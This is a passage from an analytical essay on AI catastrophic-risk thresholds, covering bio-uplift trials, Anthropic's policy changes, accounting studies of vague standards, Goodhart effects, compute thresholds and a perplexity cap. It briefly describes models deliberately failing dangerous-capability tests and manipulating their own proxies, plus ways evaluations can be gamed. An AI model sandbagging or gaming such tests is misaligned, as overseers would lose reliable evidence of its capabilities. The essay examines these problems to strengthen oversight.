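Forecasters who saw the results didn't all revise their risk estimates in the same direction either. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. After 65 of the 77 learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, 26 lowered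 their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, roughly double its original level, so the forecasters expected the danger to increase much less than the fivefold uplift in the laboratory. But they had just misjudged the actual trial, and the evidence for a numerical limit on biological risk is weak in other respects too.

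The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some of the low success rate, which people had blamed on novices' lack of hands-on skill, may therefore have been due to the models' bad advice. If so, a trial of newer models could find more uplift even if novices were no better in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had warned against using their results as a worst case.

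### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4 before anyone had run the laboratory trial. Its system card distinguishes tests that can show a model is below a threshold from tests that can show it has crossed one. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is harder because it usually takes a human uplift trial. Anthropic mostly tried to show that its models were below the thresholds, and it succeeded with Sonnet 4.

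Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 gave significant uplift. The score of 2.53 times was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the margin too small to be reassuring. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, although it did poorly at others. Anthropic released the model under a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk but hadn't ruled it out.

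A company that mechanically applied Anthropic's own figure, treating uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable, would have released Opus 4 under the weaker protections. Anthropic used stronger ones because the result was doubtful and it had put the burden of proof on itself.

Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Anthropic had published the trial scores, but it keeps some of its biological test results and cut-offs secret for security reasons, so outsiders could not fully reconstruct how it had weighed the evidence.

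OpenAI has also applied safeguards when it could not show that a model was below a threshold. Both companies can therefore apply safeguards for years without saying that their models are dangerous.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic described this as a general problem when it replaced its policy in February 2026. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick and easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

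According to the Risk Report published with the new policy, Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 48% on a virology test on which human experts average 22%. It also beat the human baseline on all four parts of a test of laboratory knowledge. Developers could take reassurance from such tests only while models did worse than people.

Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial with Opus 4.6, so the report gave the result for Opus 4 from nine months earlier. Anthropic explained that it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result decides which protections the model gets. Models more capable than Opus 4 get the stricter protections automatically. This is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, but it means the company stops collecting the best evidence about whether its strongest models have passed the threshold, and by how much. It concluded, with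 high uncertainty, that its models under the stricter protections "potentially do meet" the threshold.

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Announcing that it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed one was much less persuasive, and Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case".

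METR, which helped with the laboratory trial, thinks better evidence can be gathered. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and that companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the money.

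This would shorten the delay, but companies would still release some models before the relevant trial had finished. METR accepts this when a company can tighten safeguards after release and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The plan doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it.

### From preset levels to written arguments

The old policy required a set of safeguards for each capability level, and Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it could not put them in place. The new policy instead recommends a strong argument as the standard.

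The Risk Report gives an example of such an argument. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need weeks or months of guidance, so an attacker would need a reliable way around the model's filters that kept working across many questions. As evidence that such methods are rare, Anthropic reports that it had found no publicly known one since May 2025, despite paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new method they reported. It concludes that its case is "sufficiently strong".

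Outsiders can challenge each step of an argument like this, which they can't do with a bare verdict of "no significant uplift". Anthropic also helps them by admitting in the report that it took longer than it had hoped to fix some of the methods that hackers reported, and that it isn't confident that a short session with the model could never give much help. But the argument still relies on a vague word, because the company has to show that attackers are not "significantly" more likely to succeed, and it decides for itself when it has done so.

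In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and moved stronger protection against theft by governments from its own obligations to its recommendations for the industry. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have signalled to everyone that the danger was serious, and that a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies a release would not get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable in return.

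Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its other argument bears more directly on vague thresholds. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because reaching that level would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

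Williams and Freund largely accept this. They point out that the old policy already had an exception for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions, and that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to think that an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. That seems right about honesty, but it doesn't follow that the new arrangement is as strict as the old one, and Williams and Freund don't claim that it is.

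The blogger thezvi is harsher. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he complains that Anthropic conceded several of his objections in substance in its August 2026 report but left its conclusions unchanged. The standard of a strong argument allows this because it doesn't specify which admissions would defeat the argument.

Whether a model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons can depend on how the threshold is worded. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models lacked the ability to "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons that could cause far more harm than past catastrophes. In May, it rewrote the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new version is based on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report states that Anthropic's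 models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold.

The new wording is probably a better test. But under the old wording, with doubts counted against the model, Anthropic might have had to treat these same models as having crossed the threshold. The documents don't show whether the company changed the threshold because it understood the danger better or because its models were getting close. Anthropic could have removed the suspicion that it was the latter by keeping the old threshold for models already near it and applying the new one only to later models.

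### Does the burden of proof make a vague line safe?

A defender of vague thresholds can argue that they do little harm if the developer has to prove that its model is below them. Every unclear case then counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to improve its tests. The decision on Opus 4 is good evidence for this view, since Anthropic acted on a doubt that it could have ignored under its own numerical threshold.

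Anthropic could also afford the decision. It writes that it put the stricter protections in place at "reasonable costs", and it had spent months developing the filters by the time it needed them. Anthropic had not yet had to do anything as expensive as halting a model to meet the burden of proof, and it removed the commitment to pause before that could happen. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that a vague threshold with the burden on the developer can produce caution when the safeguards are ready and cheap enough to use. Based on this, METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

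Even where the rule works, it stops being informative once models do too well on the quick tests. Opus 4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 both had the status "not ruled out", and both got the stricter protections as a precaution. But a government could not have learned from that status how much closer Opus 4.6 was to real danger. A developer planning its next model would learn only that it should expect to apply the same safeguards again, not when they would stop being enough.

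Someone also has to enforce the burden. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, and that the company otherwise judges its own progress. According to The Next Web, by August 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to demand an outside audit of the reports but had not used it. A company that only has to satisfy itself can meet the burden by finding its own argument convincing. Experiments on how people read vague rules give some idea of how often that is likely to happen.

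## Do people read vague limits in their own favour?

Critics of vague thresholds suspect that companies will interpret them in their own favour. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify a fast release while claiming to keep much the same commitments as its competitors. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below risk thresholds. That concern also applies to thresholds stated entirely in numbers.

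The most relevant experiments come from accounting and tax, where professionals have long applied phrases such as "probable" and "reasonably estimated" while working for people who want a particular answer.

### Disagreement without a motive

People read vague words differently even when they have nothing to gain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, attaches words such as "likely" to its findings and publishes a table of the probabilities they stand for. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability each term conveyed. One group saw only the sentences, another could also consult the table, and a third saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Printing the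 numbers beside the word produced better agreement than providing a separate table or no definition.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. It found that laypeople took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. If company statements have the same effect, readers told that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" will assume a higher probability than the company had in mind.

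Both studies concern what a word means. A developer also has to judge how large the risk is, and numbers have helped less with that. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviewed experiments and surveys on how accountants, auditors and tax advisers apply their rules. American companies had to record an expected loss if it was "probable" and they could reasonably estimate it. Audit managers differed widely over what "probable" meant, and their readings shifted between accounting contexts in ways the standard-setters had not intended. But asking auditors for numbers didn't reliably bring their own risk judgements closer together. One study in the review found more consensus with numbers, and two found more with phrases.

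It may help to ask people for a number before a phrase. In *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5*, accounting students who started from a probability were quite consistent in choosing the matching phrase from the accounting standard, whereas people who go from phrase to number give unstable answers that depend on context.

### Professionals with a preferred answer

Disagreement of this kind becomes a safety problem, rather than just a nuisance, if people choose the reading that suits them. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) tested this in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*. They asked experienced auditors to decide whether a client could use an aggressive accounting method, meaning one that tilts the accounts the way management wants. The answer depended on whether the client could "reasonably estimate" an amount.

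The experiment used two versions of the accounting standard. In one, auditors could justify the aggressive method by deciding that the amount could be "reasonably estimated", and in the other, the same decision justified the conservative method. Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied the risk that the client would lead to a lawsuit against the auditor or damage the auditor's reputation. When that risk was moderate, auditors allowed the aggressive method and interpreted "reasonably estimated" in whichever way supported it. When the risk was high, they insisted on the conservative method and interpreted the phrase to support that instead.

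The auditors stretched the same words in opposite directions when the two versions reversed what the phrase implied, so they can't simply have had a lax idea of a reasonable estimate. This supports the critics' view that people read vague limits in their own interest, but it also shows that self-interest can lead to a strict reading. An AI company that fears a scandal more than a delay has a reason to read "significant uplift" broadly.

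Numbers seem harder than words to interpret in one's own favour. Earlier research had found that people assess probabilities in words and in numbers almost equivalently. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, predicted that differences would appear when people wanted to reach a particular conclusion, and an accounting experiment supported this. Piercey found that people could adjust several attributes of a phrase to justify the conclusion they preferred. For example, an assessor who calls a risk "low but not negligible" can stress "low" before a release and "not negligible" after an accident. An assessor who wrote 2% has less room to reinterpret the estimate, though nobody can check a single estimate of 2% against one outcome either.

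These experiments are better evidence about the direction of a bias than about its size. Nelson likewise uses such studies to say what people will tend to do more often, not to predict how often they will do it in practice.

### Where the bias goes when a standard gets stricter

Tightening a vague standard may not make decisions more cautious. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson tested a stricter standard on professional tax preparers in 1995. According to Nelson's later review, preparers given the stricter standard compensated by interpreting the evidence more liberally, and their decisions were just as aggressive as those of preparers given the looser one.

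Nelson describes the tougher standard as "more stringent", not as numerical, so this account doesn't prove that people get around numbers as easily as words. But people can get around a numerical standard in the same way whenever they have to judge the evidence. Ventry and Borden, in *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers*, describe duties that require American tax lawyers to estimate how strong a client's position is and to express the estimate with numerical precision. If a position needs a 40% chance of success, a lawyer who wants to approve it can't change what 40% means, but can read the case law a little more favourably.

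Tests of AI models leave plenty of room for self-serving judgements. Evaluators decide how hard to push a model to show what it can do, whom to recruit and how to mark the answers. If markers in Anthropic's planning trial had given the internet-only group 30% instead of 25%, the uplift from Opus 4 would have fallen from about 2.5 times to 2.1 times. A company with a numerical threshold would then have had more reassuring evidence without changing the threshold.

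Some procedures that look like checks don't remove the bias. In a study that Nelson reviews, Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher found that auditors thought their choices were easier to justify after consulting another partner. This was true regardless of how aggressive the choice was or how far they had followed the partner's advice. So readers learn little from a company's statement that it consulted outside experts unless the company also publishes what they advised.

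Judgments can also depend on when people hear a superior's view. Nelson reports an experiment by Wilks in which audit managers judged whether a client was likely to stay in business. They were more likely to agree with a partner's preliminary view, particularly if they heard it before looking at the evidence. AI evaluators could guard against this by recording their verdict before anyone senior tells them what the company hopes to find.

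### A precise rule helps the person who has to say no

Precise standards have a clear advantage for people who check someone else's work. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 audit managers and partners about clients who had tried to steer reported profits towards a figure they wanted, and the auditors described 515 attempts. The researchers counted an accounting standard as precise if it contained a quantitative threshold or expressly allowed or prohibited the treatment. They also recorded whether the client had restructured the deal, for example by changing a contract, or had only made a convenient judgement about it.

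| Share of attempts that the auditor made the client correct | Deal not restructured | Deal restructured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 39% of 292 | 33% of 21 | 39% of 313 |
| Precise standard | 62% of 156 | 15% of 46 | 51% of 202 |

Auditors were more likely to overrule the client when the standard was precise, unless the client had built the deal around the rule. Such deals made up 23% of the attempts under precise standards, compared with 7% under imprecise ones. These figures come from auditors' recollections, and clients weren't assigned to standards at random, so they can't prove that precision caused the difference. They also leave out attempts that auditors never noticed or that a clear rule deterred.

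An experiment by Knapp, which Nelson also reviews, supports the same conclusion. Members of audit committees, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, were more likely to back the auditor in a dispute with management when the rules were objective than when they called for judgement. By analogy, a safety team that wants to delay a release would find it easier to persuade its board by showing that a numerical limit had been breached than by giving its own view of what is "significant".

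### When vague wording makes people more careful

Chief financial officers who apply a standard to their own company's accounts have reacted differently. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which they decided how to classify a lease. Companies often prefer to call a lease an operating lease, because a capital lease appears on the balance sheet as debt. The American rule at the time required companies to classify a lease as capital if it covered at least 75% of the asset's expected useful life. The international rule required this if the lease covered "the major part" of that life.

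Under the vaguer standard, the finance chiefs were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with one another more. A strong audit committee made them less aggressive than a weak one did, but only under the precise standard.

One explanation is that people can be sure they are safe when a threshold is precise. Under the American rule, a lease covering 74% of an asset's life is clearly below the threshold. Under the international rule, the finance chief might have to persuade a regulator that 74% isn't "the major part". Agoglia and colleagues found that concern about being second-guessed by regulators, and a desire to reflect the economic substance of the deal, helped explain the more cautious decisions.

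Other studies offer some support for this. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Peytcheva gave participants a financial incentive to call a picture a rabbit when it could also be seen as a duck. When the picture was relatively clear, it made no difference whether their instructions were detailed rules or general principles. When it was more ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the general principles than under the detailed rules. Psaros and Trotman also found more aggressive reporting under detailed rules when preparers decided whether to consolidate a company's accounts, but the difference was marginal.

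Hunter and colleagues partly repeated the lease experiment, and their result complicates the earlier findings. Their 135 participants, from the United States and Bangladesh, had experience preparing accounts and had worked for 18 years on average. The fictional company's profit was just short of what analysts expected, and an operating lease would close the gap. Half the participants read that executives received much of their pay in shares they could sell at any time, and the other half read that executives had to hold the shares for at least five years. Participants then rated the lease from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), so a higher score is more cautious.

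| When executives can sell their shares | "The major part" | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 6.93 | 5.60 |
| After five years or more | 5.09 | 6.39 |

The vague wording produced more caution than the numerical rule with short-term incentives, as in the original experiment, but less with long-term incentives. Averaged over both, the wording made almost no difference (6.05 for the vague wording and 5.99 for the numerical rule). The gap under each type of incentive was a modest 1.3 points or so, roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Neither gap would be statistically significant on its own in an ordinary two-sided test, but the reversal between them is significant.

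Hunter and colleagues expected long-term incentives to make people worry less about regulators and more about keeping debt off the balance sheet. Their evidence is mixed. Concern about economic substance explained part of the change under the vague standard, but fear that regulators would second-guess them didn't explain people's answers in any group.

Scores under the 75% rule were also as spread out as scores under "the major part". The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth, and participants had to judge whether the renewal terms were enough of a bargain for that year to count. People who accepted the 75% rule could therefore still reach different answers.

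Participants also said what percentage they thought "the major part" meant. Those who had applied the phrase put the minimum at 63% on average, well below the numerical rule's 75%. A lower minimum covers more leases, so their reading was, on average, stricter than the numerical rule. But only 26 of the 67 put the minimum between 70% and 80%, so a company could not have predicted how any one of them would read the phrase.

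Most of the experiments with auditors found the opposite. Nelson describes a fairly large body of research in which vaguer standards led to more aggressive reporting. In one study by Trompeter, audit partners were more likely to let a client raise its reported income when the standard was less precise. Different needs among auditors and finance chiefs could explain much of the conflict. An auditor can cite a precise rule to resist pressure from a client, while a finance chief who fears a regulator can use one to defend aggressive reporting. Nelson adds that most of these experiments took place in settings where incentives favoured aggressive reporting. If penalties are severe, people may stay further from a vague limit because they can't be sure where it is. Nelson therefore recommends standards imprecise enough to offer no safe harbour, combined with vigorous enforcement.

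### Do experts agree on AI risk terms?

There is much less evidence about the vocabulary of AI risk. In the closest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds and let them see one another's ratings and reasons. The experts rated how vulnerable groups such as users and developers were to 24 AI risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of the answers were within one point of the median.

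The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap is expected, since a median at the top of the scale means that at least half the experts chose the same answer. But the test for consensus was looser in the middle of the scale, where three of the five possible answers counted as agreement, than at the top, where only two did. This is discouraging for thresholds based on words like "meaningful" and "significant", because people applying them must also pick a point somewhere in the middle of a range.

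Saeri and colleagues attached numbers to some of their terms. Harm was "catastrophic" if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That loss figure is a hundred times California's figure for property damage. For harms that are hard to count, they used descriptions such as global democratic collapse. They acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind and that the descriptions may not be equivalent to the numbers.

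Other studies suggest that the field has little shared vocabulary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for one, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% of AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as money or computing power. Schuett and colleagues warn that participants in their survey may have understood key terms differently.

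None of these studies gave experts the same test results and asked whether a model provided "significant uplift". They show that people use AI risk terms loosely, but not that anyone deliberately interprets them in their own favour.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble the finance chiefs more than the auditors, because they apply the threshold to their own product. But the finance chiefs worked under regulators who could challenge their accounts. Developers have less to fear, since California's fines for breaking a safety framework are small for the largest developers. Without a credible outside check, there is much less reason to expect vague wording to make developers careful.

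Incentives probably matter as much for developers as they did for Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors. If so, Anthropic, which was cautious about Opus 4 when the safeguards were manageable, may be less cautious when a strict reading would mean a long delay. But some AI staff believe that a catastrophe could kill them and their families, which gives them a motive for caution that no auditor in these experiments had.

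The tax preparers' habit of reinterpreting the evidence may be a bigger problem for AI. A lease involves only a few relevant facts, whereas a developer may have weeks of test results for a model, many of them open to interpretation. If a rule replaced "significant" with a number but didn't also fix how to run and score the tests, much of the argument would probably move from the threshold to the tests.

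AI developers can also change the standard itself, which none of the experiments allowed. A finance chief can't rewrite "the major part" in a lease accounting standard, but Anthropic has reworded its own threshold for novel weapons. A company can change a numerical limit too, but the change is easier to see. Readers would notice if a limit rose from 2.8 times to 4, whereas the meaning of "significant" can drift without anyone editing the document.

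Researchers could test developers directly by giving evaluators inside and outside the companies the same results and randomly assigning each one a threshold of either "significant uplift" or a fixed multiple. They could also tell half of each group that a positive verdict would delay a release. If the prospect of a delay made company evaluators more lenient only with the vague threshold, the critics would be right to blame the wording. If it made them more lenient with both thresholds, a better definition wouldn't be enough, and someone else would have to make the decision.

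## What goes wrong when the limit is a metric?

Developers have less room to reinterpret a number than a word like "significant", but a number also gives everyone in the company a figure to aim at. Goodhart effects are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Almost every numerical limit on AI risk is open to this problem, because developers can't measure a catastrophe in advance and have to measure a proxy instead.

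### Four ways a proxy can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Picking the best score then selects partly for real quality and partly for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and may release one only if it scores below 50 on a test of dangerous virology skills. All 20 have a true score of 54, but chance varies each result with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 48.4 on average. The developer could release that version in good faith, although it is as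 dangerous as the other 19.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that this form is the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a test is can correct for the noise. In this example, that means averaging all 20 results.

How much harm the selection does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes a measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen, the Goodhart effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough relative to the spread of true values, the ranking can reverse, so that among the top scores a higher measured value goes with a lower true one. Safety tests can produce errors of this kind. For instance, a software fault might cut a dangerous model off from its tools, so that it scores close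 to zero. A company that keeps only its most reassuring results may then be selecting results from broken tests.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. For example, developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model is trained on ordinary answers. If the developer optimizes hard enough for high predicted ratings, the language model starts to produce answers unlike any of those, and the predictions can be badly wrong. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

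Causal Goodhart occurs when people act on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a developer that rewards length will get longer answers that are no better.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the proxy. METR's best-known chart shows how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection whose public appendix describes each of them. A developer that wanted a higher score could write or buy training data for those types of task, while one that wanted to stay under a limit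 could use the appendix to leave such tasks out of its training data.

The model itself may also be the adversary, for example if it deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their own proxies, but that it was plausible later models would do so.

### Testing until the model passes

A developer can also game a limit without changing the model or the test, by running the test repeatedly. If a model is exactly at the limit, each noisy test might have a 50% chance of putting it on the permitted side. Over ten independent tests, the developer would then get at least one pass 99.9% of the time, since the chance of failing all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If the developer has to show only one passing result, the limit almost never stops this model.

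Repeating a test until the model passes also works for models that clearly exceed the limit. A model with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10). These figures assume that the results are independent. In practice, the same model gives similar results on the same questions, so repetition helps less unless the developer also varies the questions, prompts or markers.

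Under the opposite rule, a model must pass all ten tests. A model at the limit would pass all ten only 0.1% of the time, but a safer model that passes 90% of individual tests would also fail about 65% of the time. Averaging all ten results is better than either rule, though it still leaves measurement error for a model very close to the limit. A lax retesting rule would weaken a ceiling like xAI's on answers to restricted queries, so whichever rule a framework adopts, the developer has to fix the number of tests in advance and publish every result.

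Developers are supposed to respond to a failed safety test by changing the model and testing it again. But if they fix only the particular failures that the test found and then reuse the same questions, the score will improve more than the model's safety does. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping a second set of questions that the developer never sees.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is much harder to game by retesting, because a developer counts its training operations only once. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 2023 US executive order used 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

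Neither number marks a known jump in danger. The drafters seem to have chosen them by looking at the models of the time. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had taken somewhat more than 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold covered the largest models then on the market. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, so that threshold was set for the next generation of models. The order also set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which implies that the same amount of computing can carry very different risks.

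A threshold on training compute goes out of date as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount, every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 25 months. This would happen even if no company were trying to avoid the threshold, because companies want cheaper training whatever the law says. It becomes a full Goodhart effect if a company also chooses its methods, or stops a training run early, to stay under the threshold.

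The 10^26-operation line has already missed some important models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. If California counts operations the same way, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and releasing one doesn't trigger the law's duties for new frontier models. They may still be above the EU's line.

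The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy for outsiders to check. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates of the compute used to train the largest models had long been too high. Without access to the developer's records, an assessor can't be as certain of the count as the developer can. The two also need to agree on what to count, such as whether the total for a small model trained on a large model's answers includes the compute used to produce those answers.

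Defenders of compute thresholds reply that these laws use compute only to decide which developers to scrutinize. The EU allows models above the 10^25 threshold, but their developers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A developer may also argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. A crude filter is acceptable for this purpose because a large but harmless model only creates some paperwork for its developer.

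This defence works better for lines that catch too many models than for lines that catch too few, because nobody looks at a dangerous model that the filter lets through. The AI Act partly covers this case, since the Commission can designate a model below the line on other grounds and can also change the line. Under California's law, a state department instead recommends updates to the definitions each year. A compute threshold works as a first filter if somebody has the power to add the models it misses, but it can't serve as the definition of unacceptable risk.

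### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different number, perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a vast amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and other methods to turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant. To measure perplexity, a developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability p that the pretrained model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

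loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. This means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction. People in this debate use "loss" and "perplexity" almost interchangeably because each can be calculated from the other.

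Pachocki bases his case on the view that the many techniques developers use are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that arises when a model learns to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, which is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

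Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

A cap on perplexity would catch improvements that a compute threshold misses, because a company's loss falls when it finds a better algorithm, even if it uses no more computing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

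Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list.

1. Companies can't easily compare their figures. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and Anthropic does the same with a different codebase.
2. The measure is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A loss of 0.76 doesn't by itself tell anyone whether a model can write malware. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.
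3. It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
4. Nobody knows the floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, but it is unclear how much further it can go or what a model near the minimum would be able to do.

The first weakness also has a technical side, because loss is averaged per token and companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with the logarithms adding up to 20 for each, a model that splits it into 20 tokens has a loss of 1.0 and one that splits it into 25 has a loss of 0.8. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. An analyst can correct for it by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also think a third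 party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every company's models. Comparability therefore looks like the easiest of the four weaknesses to fix.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan described the third and most damaging weakness on December 4, when he replied to Pachocki and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it is a poor basis for a limit because models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Faisal reports the figures below. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

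| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
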